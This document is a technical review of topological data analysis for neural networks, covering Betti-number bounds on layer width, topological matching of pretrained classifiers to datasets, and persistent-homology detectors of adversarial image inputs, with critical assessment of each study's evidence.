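m + 2(β0 − 1) + Σ (m − 2(d − k − 1)) βk

units, where the sum runs over k from 1 to d, and for the second to have β0 + β1 + … + βd. For the hexagon with a hole, d = 2, m = 6 and β0 = β1 = 1, so the formula gives 12 and 2, close to the direct count. But m describes the shape's geometry, and persistent homology does not supply it.

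The corresponding lower bound depends only on Betti numbers. For two hidden layers of widths d₁ and d₂, it is

d₁d₂ + d₂ ≥ 2(β0 + β1 + … + βd) − 2.

The lower bound alone would allow networks that are far too small. For the hexagon with a hole, its right-hand side is 2, so a network with one unit in each layer satisfies the bound but could not do the task. The hole belongs to the other class and is completely enclosed, so by the theorem of Beise and colleagues at least one layer needs three units.

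*Constructive Bounds for the Topological Expressivity of Neural Networks* also gives a formula for layer widths in terms of Betti numbers, but these Betti numbers describe the set of outputs that a network produces. For outputs with the topology of a circle, the formula gives a hidden layer of five units and an output layer of two. It may be useful for problems such as regression, which have no decision boundary, but it does not give the widths needed to separate two classes.

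### Training on data of known homology

Guss and Salakhutdinov trained networks on artificial data to find out which Betti numbers each architecture could learn, because the theoretical bounds known at the time applied only to the sum of the Betti numbers.

Guss and Salakhutdinov sampled 5,000 points in the plane for each dataset. They used discs and circles of similar size and left gaps between the classes to make learning easier. The simplest dataset had β0 = 1 and β1 = 0, and the most complex had β0 = 30 and β1 = 30. The networks had one to six layers of ReLU units. The first layer had between 1 and 500 units, and each later layer had as many units as the data had pieces. They trained each architecture from 100 random starting points, recorded the classification error during training, and then computed the Betti numbers of the trained network's decision region.

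They found a threshold width, which they call h_phase, below which even the best network failed to learn the data. On a dataset with β0 = 2 and β1 = 1, for example, three-layer networks did not converge with fewer than four units in the first layer. In another comparison, a single layer of 12 units could learn two discs, but no single layer of 12 or fewer could learn two discs and two rings. A layer of 26 could learn both datasets. At the threshold, training took longer as the Betti numbers increased, and adding units beyond the threshold shortened the training time.

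From these results, they conjecture that the largest possible β0 grows at least as fast as h^ℓ, where h is the width of the first layer and ℓ is the number of layers. Ergen and Grillo later proved this conjecture. Guss and Salakhutdinov then use it to derive a minimum width,

h_phase ≥ C · β0^(1/ℓ),

where C is a constant.

This step reverses the direction of the bound. A lower bound on the number of pieces a layer of width h can form gives a sufficient width. Proving that a smaller width must fail requires an upper bound on that number.

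If the formula describes what networks can represent, a simple construction shows that it is wrong for one layer. The construction uses a function a(x) that rises from 0 to 1 and back p times, and a function b(y) that does the same. Each bends 2p + 1 times and needs one ReLU unit per bend, so the two need 4p + 2 units in total. The region where a(x) + b(y) > 1.5 consists of p² separate diamonds, one wherever two peaks coincide. With p = 7, 30 units produce 49 pieces, and with p = 25, 102 units produce 625. The required width therefore grows with the square root of β0 for pieces arranged in a grid, not in proportion to β0 as the formula predicts. The upper bound of Ergen and Grillo gives a valid but low minimum width. For 30 pieces in the plane, it rules out only single layers of seven units or fewer.

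The formula could still describe how wide a layer must be for training to succeed. That may be much wider than the minimum needed to represent the data, because training can miss a solution even when one exists. Nguyen and colleagues give an example in which blue inputs have an x-coordinate between −2 and −1 or between 1 and 2, with red inputs in between. Two leaky ReLU units can give blue two separate regions if both ignore the y-coordinate. Their weights are then multiples of each other, so the full-rank condition fails and the theorem does not apply. But when they trained a classifier on samples from this problem, random variation in the data and training process gave it full-rank weights, and its blue region was connected.

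Guss and Salakhutdinov sometimes conflate what a network can represent with what it learns in training. They found that single-layer networks rarely learned loops, and they infer that the largest possible β1 approaches 2, the number of inputs, as depth increases. Ergen and Grillo's construction contradicts this, because ten layers of four units can form 256 × 255 = 65,280 loops. Guss and Salakhutdinov's experiment could not have detected so many, because it used targets with one and two loops and measured success as the ratio of the network's Betti number to the data's, capped at 1.

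Ergen and Grillo prove that the construction's topology survives small changes to the weights, but training from random weights may never come close to it. Lee and colleagues obtained a more encouraging result for simple shapes. Gradient descent, the standard training method, found the network they had predicted for the hexagon with a hole, with one first-layer unit along each side. They also prove that for networks that start close enough to a target polytope, a path exists along which the training error falls steadily to zero, but they do not prove that gradient descent must follow it.

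### The selection procedure on real data

Guss and Salakhutdinov propose a procedure with three steps:

1. Compute the persistent homology of the data.
2. Choose a minimum lifetime, and count only the pieces and loops that last longer.
3. Use the resulting β0 and β1 to estimate the minimum width of the first layer.

For the third step, they fitted a formula to the results of single-layer networks on their artificial data:

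estimated width ≥ β1 · C · β0^(1/ℓ) + 2.

For a class with no loops, the formula's first term is zero, so the estimate is 2 whether the class consists of one disc or 30. But by the theorem of Beise and colleagues, a layer of two units cannot enclose even a single disc.

They tested the procedure on four datasets from OpenML, a public repository, including one of speech sounds. For each dataset, they trained networks with one to four layers at a range of widths and checked the estimated width against the lowest average error at each width. The error at the estimated width was near zero for all four. An overestimate would also give a low error, so this result supports the procedure only to the extent that clearly narrower networks did worse. They call these findings preliminary and report that, where the method failed, the choice of minimum lifetime had greatly affected the estimate. They argue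 that a poor choice does little harm, because a minimum set too low gives a network that is larger than necessary but still learns, and one set too high still gives a starting point for a search.

Images require another compromise, a reduction in dimension. Guss and Salakhutdinov reduced the car pictures in CIFAR-10 from 3,072 dimensions to three, using a method that tries to preserve each image's position relative to its neighbours. They then built a complex from 1,000 cars. It had more than 20 million simplices, and computing its persistence diagram took 8.4 minutes. They found several short-lived loops and a larger one that lasted from 0.625 to 0.82, and they attribute the loops to cars photographed from different angles.

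This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Reducing the images to three dimensions can change their homology, and Guss and Salakhutdinov claim only that a sufficiently accurate reduction roughly preserves it. The larger loop dies at 1.3 times the scale at which it appears, compared with 3.3 times for the circle of twelve points in the first section. Even if the loop is real, it matters for classification only if images from another class lie inside it.

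Lee and colleagues obtain widths for image datasets by a different route. They train a network to separate one class from all the others, remove units that do not affect the result, and read the polytopes off the units that remain. The digit 0 in MNIST needs a single polytope with four faces. For every MNIST digit, one polytope with at most eight faces is enough. Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 need at most two polytopes per class. By combining the simplest polytopes for each class, Lee and colleagues arrive at these widths:

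| Dataset | Inputs | First hidden layer | Second hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 47 | 10 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 784 | 90 | 14 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 178 | 12 |

(For CIFAR-10, the smallest covers in their own results add up to 173 and 11.)

These networks are very small, but the table does not show which network to train for a new problem. Lee and colleagues fitted the polytopes to the training and test images together, aiming for 99.99% accuracy on both. The widths are therefore enough to reproduce known labels, but provide little evidence of accuracy on new images. The procedure also requires training a network before it can produce an architecture. Lee and colleagues leave open whether their polytopes are the simplest possible.

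The polytopes also suggest that real classes may have too little topology for Betti numbers to be useful in choosing a network. A convex polytope is one piece with no holes, so if one polytope separates a digit from the rest, the digit's region has β0 = 1 and all its other Betti numbers are zero. With four faces in 784 dimensions, the polytope is also unbounded, since a bounded one needs at least 785 faces. The path and loop experiments of Fawzi and colleagues and of Swaminathan and Akgün on ImageNet classifiers also suggest simple topology. If good classifiers have regions with one piece and no loops, even a linear classifier, which has no hidden layers, satisfies a lower bound based on β0 and β1.

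Guss and Salakhutdinov suggest using their estimate to start or narrow an automated search for an architecture. Computing homology is worthwhile only if the estimate leads to an equally accurate network in fewer training runs than a search that starts from default widths. Their comparison on the four datasets does not measure this, because they trained networks across the whole range of widths, and someone who has done that can choose the network with the lowest validation error without the estimate.

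## Matching a pretrained model to a dataset

Someone with a classification problem can also look for a network that someone else has already trained. *neuralRank* (Desai, Chu and colleagues, 2019) treats searching and ranking collections of such models as a problem in its own right. The obvious way to choose a model is to run each one on some labelled examples and keep the one that makes the fewest mistakes. Ramamurthy and colleagues have in mind a marketplace where customers often cannot do this or adjust a model's settings. The customer's data may be private and the vendor's model proprietary, so Li and colleagues see an advantage in matching the two using summaries that reveal little about either.

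Ramamurthy and colleagues propose summarizing the complexity of a decision boundary with a single number. The customer computes this number for the dataset, the vendor computes it for each model, and the customer chooses the model whose number is closest to the dataset's.

### The complexity score

Both numbers come from the locally scaled complex described earlier, with the true labels for a dataset and, for a model, its predictions on the test images of its original task. The program counts the pieces and loops of the complex at each value of the multiplier κ and adds up the counts:

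score = Σκ (β0 + β1).

For example, suppose κ takes three values. The complex has 3, 2 and 1 pieces at these values, and 0, 1 and 1 loops, so the score is 6 + 2 = 8. Ramamurthy and colleagues also tried the sums for pieces and loops separately.

For the 0s and 4s in MNIST, the score is 479, with 388 from pieces and 91 from loops. If κ takes 100 values, as in the demonstration on points in the plane, this is an average of about four pieces and one loop per value. The lowest score in MNIST is 162, for 0s and 1s, and the highest is 2,396, for 4s and 9s. High-scoring pairs tend to be digits that look alike.

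The score does not measure where the boundary lies. In MNIST, the digit pairs 0 and 2, 2 and 6, and 4 and 6 all score 748. By this score, a network trained to separate 4s from 6s matches a dataset of 0s and 2s as well as a network trained on 0s and 2s does.

### Forty-five pairs of classes

MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10 have ten classes each, which gives 45 pairs of classes per collection. Ramamurthy and colleagues trained one network to separate each pair, using a small convolutional design for MNIST and Fashion MNIST and a larger one, VGG, for CIFAR-10. They then treated each pair in turn as a customer's dataset. They ran the five models with the closest scores and the five with the farthest on that dataset, and subtracted the average accuracy of the farthest five from that of the closest five.

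The closest models did better on average in all three collections, whichever of the three sums was used. The closest still did better among models that were more complex than the dataset. But among the less complex models, the farthest did about as well as the closest on MNIST and slightly better on the other two collections.

The farthest models in the less complex group are the simplest ones, so in both groups the simpler models did at least as well. This pattern is consistent with a rule of choosing the model with the lowest score and ignoring the customer's data. Ramamurthy and colleagues did not compare matching with this rule. They conclude that their score can identify a level of complexity below which a model generalises poorly, but their results for simpler models suggest the opposite.

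The choice of the farthest five also makes the comparison hard to interpret. In the scores from their 2018 preprint, the same five MNIST models (4 and 9, 3 and 5, 5 and 8, 7 and 9, and 3 and 8) are the farthest for 32 of the 45 datasets. Fashion MNIST has a similar group, which includes the models for pullovers versus coats and T-shirts versus shirts. A network trained on such a pair has learned a fine distinction that may be useless for other pairs. If these five models do badly on nearly every other dataset, the closest five will do better even if matching has no value.

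Ramamurthy and colleagues also do not mention excluding a dataset's own model from the five closest. Suppose the other four models are right half the time, no better than guessing. Adding a model that is right 99.6% of the time, the average for MNIST networks on their own pairs, raises the group's average from 50% to about 60%. This may not affect the result for more complex models, because a model with the same score as the dataset is neither more nor less complex.

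The 95% confidence intervals around the differences may also be too narrow, because the results for the 45 class pairs are not independent. Each class appears in nine pairs, and all the pairs use the same models.

### The example of 0s and 4s

Ramamurthy and colleagues illustrate the method with three models and the dataset of 0s and 4s, which scores 479.

| Model trained on | Score | Accuracy on 0s and 4s |
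|---|---|---|
| 0 and 4 | 479 | 99.95% |
| 0 and 9 | 525 | 96.08% |
| 0 and 5 | 1,058 | 63.41% |

Accuracy falls as the scores move apart, and the last model does only slightly better than always answering "0", which would be right for about half the images. However, the model for 6 and 9 scores 509, which is closer to 479 than 525 is, but Ramamurthy and colleagues leave it out of the example and don't give its accuracy on 0s and 4s.

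The resemblance between 4s and 9s could explain the same figures. When the model for 0 and 9 receives a 4, it only needs to classify the image as more like a 9 than a 0. The model for 0 and 5 lacks this advantage. The scores suggest that 4s are much harder to tell from 9s than from 5s, since the pair 4 and 9 scores 2,396 and the pair 4 and 5 scores 680.

Testing the models on a dataset of 0s and 7s would help to separate the two explanations. The dataset scores 349, and the closest model apart from its own is the one for 1 and 4, at 360. The model for 0 and 9 is much further away, at 525, but it is the better match by visual likeness because 7s look like 9s. If it did better than the model for 1 and 4, choosing by score would have given the wrong model. The networks are already trained, so this test would take a few minutes.

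### Which output means which class

A model trained on 0s and 9s never outputs "4", so measuring its accuracy on 0s and 4s requires counting "9" as "4". This choice is easy when the two tasks share a class, as they do for every model in the example. There is no obvious way to match the labels when the tasks share no class, as with the model trained on 1s and 4s and the dataset of 0s and 7s. Most of the comparisons among 45 models and 45 datasets have no shared class, and Ramamurthy and colleagues do not state their rule for matching labels.

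One possible rule matches digits by order, so that the smaller digit in the model's pair stands for the smaller digit in the dataset's pair. If someone uses this rule to apply the model for 4 and 9 to a dataset of 0s and 4s, every 4 the model recognises counts as a mistake, because 4 is the smaller digit for the model but the larger one in the dataset. Even if the model recognised every 4, its accuracy could not exceed about 50%. This model is one of the five farthest from the dataset. The closest five include the model for 0 and 9 and possibly the one for 3 and 4, depending on whether the dataset's own model counts. Both have the shared digit in the same position as the dataset does, so the rule could produce part of the reported advantage in cases like this one.

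Another rule is to try both assignments and keep the more accurate one, which guarantees at least 50% accuracy. This avoids the problem with order, but the customer has to run the model on labelled examples, which the marketplace is supposed to make unnecessary.

The score cannot determine whether a pretrained model matches a dataset. Edges of the complex depend only on whether two points have the same label, so swapping the two labels leaves every edge in place. If a vendor swapped the model's outputs for 0 and 4, its score would still be 479, but its accuracy would fall from 99.95% to 0.05%.

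### Identical scores for models and data

The 2018 preprint has separate tables of scores for datasets and models, but the two sets of scores are identical for both pieces and loops in all three collections. A model with no errors must have the same score as its dataset, but these models make errors. Their average accuracy is 99.61% for MNIST, 98.39% for Fashion MNIST and 96.78% for CIFAR-10. Each pair has about 2,000 test images, so the CIFAR-10 models mislabel about 64 images each on average.

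A few changed labels might leave the sums unchanged, but dozens are very unlikely to do so for both pieces and loops in pair after pair, especially since a single wrong label can create a piece that lasts through the whole range of κ. Either the preprint contains the same tables twice by mistake, or the program used the true labels for both. In the second case, the experiment compared datasets with other datasets and never measured a model.

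The abstract of the 2019 conference version by Ramamurthy and colleagues names the same three collections and says the work aims to help AI marketplaces function. Neither point is relevant to the duplicated tables. Ramamurthy and colleagues have published their code, so users can recompute the scores from a model's actual predictions instead of relying on the preprint.

Even correct scores would depend mostly on the task and little on the individual model, because accurate models for the same task label its test images almost identically. A vendor could estimate a model's score from the task's test data without running the model. A customer couldn't use the scores to choose among ten accurate networks for the same task, or to find out which is easiest to attack.

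### Choosing among classifiers for the same task

Li and colleagues tested topological selection in a setting that avoids the problems of visual likeness and label assignment. All their candidates were trained for the customer's own task. The three tasks, from Banknote, MNIST and CIFAR-10, were those of the labelling tests described earlier. For each task they trained four families of classifier on only 100 or 200 examples:

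- nearest-neighbour classifiers, which take a vote among an input's 1 to 29 nearest training examples
- support vector machines with polynomial boundaries of degree 1 to 14
- neural networks with one to six layers
- decision trees with a depth of 1 to 27

They then collected labels for part of a separate pool of examples, selected either at random or with S². They chose the classifier whose persistence diagram had the smallest bottleneck distance from that of the labelled examples, rather than comparing scores. They did this once using loops and once using pieces. They also tried averaging the output probabilities of the topologically chosen classifier with those of the classifier that made the fewest errors on the same labels.

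The table gives the error rates for random labelling of 15% of the pool. The last column combines the classifier chosen by loops with the one chosen by validation error.

| Task | Classifier | Chosen by loops | Chosen by pieces | Loops and validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banknote | Nearest neighbours | 10.7% | 5.1% | 1.8% |
| Banknote | Support vector machine | 37.5% | 16.7% | 2.6% |
| Banknote | Neural network | 43.2% | 2.2% | 0.7% |
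| Banknote | Decision tree | 20.0% | 14.9% | 7.4% |
| MNIST | Nearest neighbours | 1.3% | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| MNIST | Support vector machine | 1.4% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| MNIST | Neural network | 2.0% | 10.5% | 1.0% |
| MNIST | Decision tree | 3.3% | 4.2% | 2.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Nearest neighbours | 30.7% | 30.5% | 29.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Support vector machine | 46.8% | 43.1% | 27.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Neural network | 31.9% | 28.0% | 26.5% |
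| CIFAR-10 | Decision tree | 36.3% | 31.2% | 31.4% |

Li and colleagues write that they use loops in their main results because earlier work found them the best summary for choosing models. In these results, loops did better than pieces on MNIST, but pieces did better on the other two tasks for every kind of classifier, so a user would not know in advance which to trust.

The Banknote neural network is the most striking failure. About 44% of Banknote examples belong to the smaller class, so a network that gave every banknote the same label would have an error rate close to 43.2%. Such a network has no boundary among the test inputs, so its diagram contains no loops. Its bottleneck distance from the data's diagram is the distance of the data's longest-lived loop from the diagonal. If all the loops in the data are short-lived, this distance is small, and a network that has learned nothing can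 get a smaller distance than one whose boundary produces a longer-lived loop. This explanation is a guess, because Li and colleagues do not report which network the method chose, but nothing in the method prevents it from choosing a network that gives every input the same label.

Using S² to choose which points to label sometimes reduced the error. For the same neural networks, the error stayed at 43.2% with a graph of three nearest neighbours, but fell to 37.3% with five and 10.6% with seven. On MNIST, however, S² with seven neighbours gave the highest neural network error of the four labelling methods, at 3.9%.

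Adding the classifier chosen by validation error lowered the error in 47 of the 48 comparisons that used loops and left it unchanged in the other. These comparisons cover all four labelling methods. Results for the Banknote neural networks suggest that most of the improvement came from the classifier chosen by validation error. With random labels, the network chosen by loops had an error of 43.2% and the one chosen by pieces had an error of 2.2%. Combining either one with the network chosen by validation error gave an error of 0.68%.

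Li and colleagues report no error rates for validation alone, in the main text or the appendix, so readers cannot tell whether adding the topologically chosen classifier improved the result, made no difference or made it worse. For Banknote, they also took the validation labels from the test examples, so about 15% of the test examples had already helped to choose the classifier. They argue that the comparison between S² and random labelling is still fair because both had this advantage. However, the overlap makes the combined error rates slightly optimistic.

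### What to compare before relying on a match

If the customer can run the models, validating them takes far fewer labels than computing the score. In the example of 0s and 4s, the two pretrained models are right 96.08% and 63.41% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, 20 randomly chosen labelled images are enough to pick the better one more than 99% of the time. The score of 479 came from about 2,000 labelled images.

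A customer with that many labels could also train a new classifier or retrain part of an existing one. Retraining changes the boundary, so the complexity of the old one may no longer matter, and it is more useful to know which model has learned the most relevant features. *Task2Vec (2019)* represents each task as a list of numbers and uses it to predict which feature extractor will suit the task. The extractors it chose performed close to the best available, and choosing them took much less computation than training and testing every candidate.

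Such criteria can fail on a wider range of problems. In *Guided Recommendation for Model Fine-Tuning*, Li, Fowlkes and colleagues analysed several hand-designed criteria using more than 400 pretrained models and 40 tasks, and traced failures to invalid assumptions and intrinsic limitations. They propose learning from records of past training instead. The experiments on 45 pairs tested topological matching on only three image collections and two network designs.

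That leaves the case where the customer cannot run the models at all. Before relying on the score there, a user should test it on tasks where running the models is possible, and compare the model it selects with the choices made by simpler rules:

1. Pick a model at random.
2. Pick the model with the lowest score, whatever the dataset.
3. Pick the model whose classes most resemble the customer's.
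4. Pick the model whose task has the most similar share of samples near the boundary, an older measure of complexity that Ramamurthy and colleagues mention but do not test.
5. Pick the model with the lowest error on a small labelled sample, such as 20 or 50 examples.

The user should leave out each dataset's own model, fix the label assignment before looking at any accuracy, and compute every score with the same settings and a similar number of samples. Some of the test tasks should share no classes with the models, because a shared class can make a poor match look good. Validation on a small sample gives a realistic target for the other rules. If matching does no better than picking the simplest model or the one with the most similar classes, the user can use those rules without computing the dataset's homology.

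## Detecting an adversarial input from the network's activation graph

The methods described so far summarise a network by its labels for many inputs or by the shape of its decision boundary. Some researchers have instead recorded what happens inside the network while it classifies a single input, and used the record to detect adversarial inputs. They hypothesise that an altered image reaches its wrong label by an unusual route through the network. These detectors do not locate the decision boundary, so they do not measure an input's margin.

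### The graph of a six-unit network

The activation graph has one vertex for each unit of the network, including the inputs and outputs. An edge joins two units in consecutive layers if one feeds the other. The strength of the edge is |w·h|, where h is the value of the first unit and w is the weight of the connection. Because of the absolute value, a signal that suppresses the next unit counts as much as an equally strong one that excites it. The edge strengths change from one input to the next because h changes, while the weights stay fixed.

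For example, suppose a network has inputs x1 and x2, hidden ReLU units h1 and h2, and output scores for "cat" and "dog". The table gives its weights and the strength of each edge for two inputs.

| Edge | Weight | Strength for (2, 1) | Strength for (1.8, 1.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 to h1 | 3 | 6 | 5.4 |
| x1 to h2 | −2 | 4 | 3.6 |
| x2 to h1 | −1 | 1 | 1.3 |
| x2 to h2 | 8 | 8 | 10.4 |
| h1 to cat | 2 | 10 | 8.2 |
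| h1 to dog | 0.4 | 2 | 1.64 |
| h2 to cat | 0.75 | 3 | 5.1 |
| h2 to dog | 1.75 | 7 | 11.9 |

For the input (2, 1), h1 is 6 − 1 = 5 and h2 is 8 − 4 = 4. The scores are 13 for "cat" and 9 for "dog". Moving the input by 0.36 to (1.8, 1.3) changes them to 13.3 and 13.54, so the label becomes "dog".

To compute persistent homology, add the edges from strongest to weakest, and add each unit together with its first edge. For (2, 1), this happens:

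1. At 10, h1 and "cat" form the first component.
2. At 8, x2 and h2 form a second component.
3. At 7, "dog" joins the second component, and at 6, x1 joins the first.
4. At 4, the edge from x1 to h2 merges the two components. By convention the older one survives, so the second component dies.
5. At 3, 2 and 1, the remaining edges join units that are already connected.

The persistence diagram therefore has one component born at 10 that never dies, and one born at 8 that dies at 4. For (1.8, 1.3), the surviving component is born at 11.9 and contains "dog", and the other is born at 8.2 and dies at 5.1. The two diagrams are similar, but "cat" and "dog" have changed places.

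The edges that connected something new for (2, 1) have strengths 10, 8, 7, 6 and 4. They form a maximum spanning forest, a set of edges that connects everything the graph connects, contains no loops and has the greatest total strength. Here the forest is a single tree because the whole graph is connected. The other three edges never changed the number of components, so leaving them out gives the same diagram. The forest also contains each unit's strongest edge, which determines when the unit appears. Zero-dimensional persistence, the part of persistent homology that tracks components, therefore depends only on the maximum spanning forest.

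In *Uncertainty of Network Topology with Applications to Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yeh and Yang (2025) use a version in which all the units are present from the start. Every component is then born at the same moment, and the diagram is the list of strengths in the forest. They ignore loops because, they say, a graph whose edges only run between two layers cannot contain any. This is wrong, since the four edges between the inputs and hidden units in the example form a loop. A better reason to ignore loops is that the graph has no triangles to fill them, so a loop never dies once it appears.

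### Four detectors for handwritten digits

Gebhart and Schrater (2017), in *Adversary Detection in Neural Networks via Persistent Homology*, built detectors for a small convolutional network that was 98.7% accurate on MNIST. One of its layers has 25.7 million connections, so they kept only the strongest 1% of edges in each layer. They then kept the components whose lifetime was above a threshold λ. They call the edges and units of these components the persistent subgraph.

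They kept the subgraph because a persistence diagram does not record which units produced its points. This matters because, in their illustrations, the diagram reflected the input image rather than the label the network assigned. The diagram for a 1 altered to be classified as a 7 looked more like the diagram for the original 1 than like the diagram for a 7 altered to be classified as a 1.

They tried four rules for flagging an image:

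- Class matching counts how often each unit appears in the subgraphs of training images from each class. It flags an image if the class that its subgraph resembles most is not the network's label.
- Average matching flags an image whose subgraph resembles all the classes unusually strongly.
- Edge weight compares the average strength of the subgraph's edges with that of training images.
- Edge count flags an image if its subgraph has far more edges than is usual for training images.

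For each of two attack settings, they altered 50 digits towards each of the nine wrong labels, which gave 450 adversarial images per setting. The second setting made the network more confident in the wrong label and changed the images about twice as much on average. The table gives the most accurate result for each rule, using 450 unaltered test images.

| Rule | Smaller changes: false alarms | Smaller changes: missed | Larger changes: false alarms | Larger changes: missed |
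|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class matching | 102 | 20 | 61 | 6 |
| Average matching | 45 | 58 | 45 | 11 |
| Edge weight | 33 | 29 | 30 | 15 |
| Edge count | 18 | 10 | 14 | 0 |

The headline accuracy of 98% is the edge-count result for the larger changes. For the smaller changes, the same rule is 96.9% accurate.

These results depend heavily on λ. With the smaller changes, halving λ from 0.1 to 0.05 increases the number of missed attacks from 10 to 158 for edge count and from 58 to 418 for average matching. Gebhart and Schrater observe that the difference in edge counts appears only near λ = 0.1. They compared the settings on the same images they used to report accuracy, so someone who had to fix λ before seeing an attack could do much worse. The 450 adversarial images also come from only 50 originals, which makes the counts less certain than they look.

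In describing the edge-weight rule, Gebhart and Schrater write that adversarial images have a lower average edge weight, but their formula flags images with a higher one. Anyone reproducing the detector would have to find out which is right.

### Recovering the true label

Gebhart, Schrater and Hylton (2019) later used the subgraphs for a different purpose in *Characterizing the Shape of Activation Space in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a support vector machine to recognise an image's class from its persistent subgraph alone, then tested it on the subgraphs of 2,000 adversarial images that the original network had misclassified. In the table, recovery is the share of these images that the support vector machine assigned to their true class.

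| Data | Activation | Network accuracy, unaltered images | Subgraph classifier accuracy, unaltered images | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ReLU | 97.6% | 89.3% | 70.3% |
| MNIST | Sigmoid | 88.8% | 89.1% | 83.4% |
| Fashion MNIST | ReLU | 90.0% | 89.3% | 80.3% |
| Fashion MNIST | Sigmoid | 80.2% | 80.0% | 73.3% |

The network's activations evidently still contain information about the original class after an attack has changed the label. But the rate at which the original class is recovered from adversarial images does not measure how often such images would be detected, because someone using the classifier does not know which images are adversarial.

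One could turn the subgraph classifier into a detector by flagging every image on which it and the network disagree. This would catch at least 70.3% of the attacks on the first network. On unaltered images, the network is right 8.3 percentage points more often than the subgraph classifier, so the two must disagree on at least 8.3% of these images, and the detector would falsely flag every one on which they disagree.

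It is also unclear whether recovery requires topology. The attacks were designed to fool the network and change the picture very little, so any second classifier might still recognise the original digit. Gebhart and colleagues do not report the obvious comparison, a support vector machine trained on raw pixels.

### The claim about holes

In the first version of this paper, titled *Adversarial Examples Target Topological Holes in Deep Networks*, Gebhart and Schrater (2019) explained adversarial examples differently. They argued that activation graphs have "holes" that make a network blind to parts of the input space. By a hole they meant a place where a unit's output is zero, so the edges leading from it vanish and later layers receive no information through it. These are not holes in the sense of homology, and the paper computes only zero-dimensional persistence, which cannot detect loops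 or cavities.

They predicted that attacks would break the activation graph into more fragments. To test this, they combined each image's persistent subgraphs into one graph and measured its size and the average eigenvalue of its Laplacian, a matrix describing the graph's connections. As predicted, adversarial images produced larger graphs with smaller average eigenvalues than unaltered images did.

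However, random noise enlarged the activation graph about as much as adversarial attacks did. In one convolutional network on MNIST, the graph averaged 1,825 units for unaltered images and between 3,285 and 3,724 for three kinds of attack. When Gebhart and Schrater instead added random noise to images until the network misclassified them, the average was 3,387.

Black pixels may explain most of this increase. A black pixel has the value zero, so all its edges have zero strength and it drops out of the graph. If an attack makes the pixel even slightly grey, it enters the graph. The smallest network had 784 inputs and 316 other units. Its average graph for an unaltered image had 457 units, which leaves about 141 pixels if all the other units are present, roughly the number covered by the strokes of a digit. For one of the attacks, every graph contained all 1,100 of the network's units. One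 could detect this greying by counting the pixels that are not completely black, without a network or any homology.

The eigenvalues add little to this evidence. In a weighted Laplacian they sum to twice the total edge strength, so adding many weak edges and new units lowers their average. In the smallest network, the average eigenvalue times the average number of units is about 82 for unaltered images and between 77 and 85 for the three attacks, so the attacks hardly changed the total edge strength but spread it over more units. For noise, the product is about 107.

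The later version drops the claim about holes. Gebhart and colleagues now argue that an attack alters the activity the original image already produces, and that small changes early in the network have larger effects in later layers. To test this, they took the edges that appeared in an image's subgraph only after the attack and looked for them in the subgraphs of unaltered images from the attack's target class. If a 3 altered so that the network classifies it as an 8 had activated the network's usual structure for 8s, the new edges should have matched those of real 8s best. They found no such pattern.

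This is better evidence than the size of the graphs because it tests a specific alternative. It does not support Gebhart and colleagues' further suggestion that the network's decision boundaries are "sponge-like", because activation graphs do not show the shape of a boundary. Fawzi and colleagues found connected regions, which are compatible with a sponge because a sponge can be in one piece, but Gebhart and colleagues did not look for holes in the input space.

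### Edges that training left weak

Goibert, Ricatte and Dohmatob (2022), in *An Adversarial Robustness Perspective on the Topology of Neural Networks*, start by observing that one can often remove most of a trained network's connections without reducing its accuracy. They suggest that ordinary inputs rely on a small set of well-trained connections, while adversarial inputs also use the rest, which they call under-optimised edges.

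The method scores each edge by how much the magnitude of its weight grew during training, |final weight| − |initial weight|, and keeps the fraction q of edges with the lowest scores. For example, a weight that grows from 0.05 to 0.60 scores 0.55, and one that shrinks from 0.30 to 0.10 scores −0.20, so the second is more likely to be kept. The choice depends only on the network, so every input gives a graph with the same edges but different edge strengths.

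Keeping fewer edges also makes the method practical for larger networks. Goibert and colleagues kept 2.5% of the edges in a small MNIST network and 5% in one for Fashion MNIST. For two larger ResNets, trained on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN (photographs of house numbers), they kept about 30% of the edges in the last convolutional and linear layers.

Their detector computes the zero-dimensional persistence diagram of this reduced graph and gives it to a one-class support vector machine. The machine learns what diagrams of ordinary inputs look like and flags those that differ. They tested it with three attacks, two that use full access to the network and one, the Boundary attack, that uses only the network's decisions. They compared it with three other detectors:

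- Local Intrinsic Dimension (LID) estimates how many dimensions the data occupy around an input, from its distances to neighbours.
- Mahalanobis measures how far an input's activations are from those typical of each class, allowing for their usual spread.
- Raw Graph uses the strengths of the same under-optimised edges directly, without homology.

The reported metric is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the detector scores a random adversarial input as more suspicious than a random ordinary one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Persistence diagrams did better than LID and Mahalanobis on three of the four datasets for every attack, and about as well on CIFAR-10. Raw Graph was competitive with LID and Mahalanobis on the two small networks but not on the ResNets.

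The method was much less successful on CIFAR-100. Persistence diagrams outperformed LID for one attack, but neither method did much better than guessing for the other two. The pretrained network came without its initial weights, so Goibert and colleagues selected edges by their final weight alone, which may have contributed to the poor results.

A detector can work well without identifying the cause of a network's vulnerability. Gebhart and Schrater's 2017 detectors also separated adversarial digits from ordinary ones, but they used the 1% of edges with the strongest signals, a quite different selection from Goibert and colleagues' under-optimised edges. An attack has to change activity somewhere in the network to change the label, so traces of it may appear in many sets of edges. However, Goibert and colleagues found that under-optimised edges gave a higher AUC than well-optimised ones on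 CIFAR-10, which gives their hypothesis some support.

Removing the under-optimised edges is a more direct test. If they make a network vulnerable, removing them should make it more robust. When Goibert and colleagues removed some of them from the MNIST network, it seemed to help, with the best results at about 67%. They conclude only that pruning might be useful, and note that earlier studies of the link between sparsity and robustness are inconclusive.

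### Topological uncertainty

Other researchers have used activation graphs to recognise inputs unlike the training data, such as photographs of clothing given to a network trained on digits. Lacombe and co-authors introduced a measure called topological uncertainty for this purpose in 2021, for networks with fixed weights. Yeh and Yang extended it to Bayesian neural networks, which have a probability distribution over possible weights.

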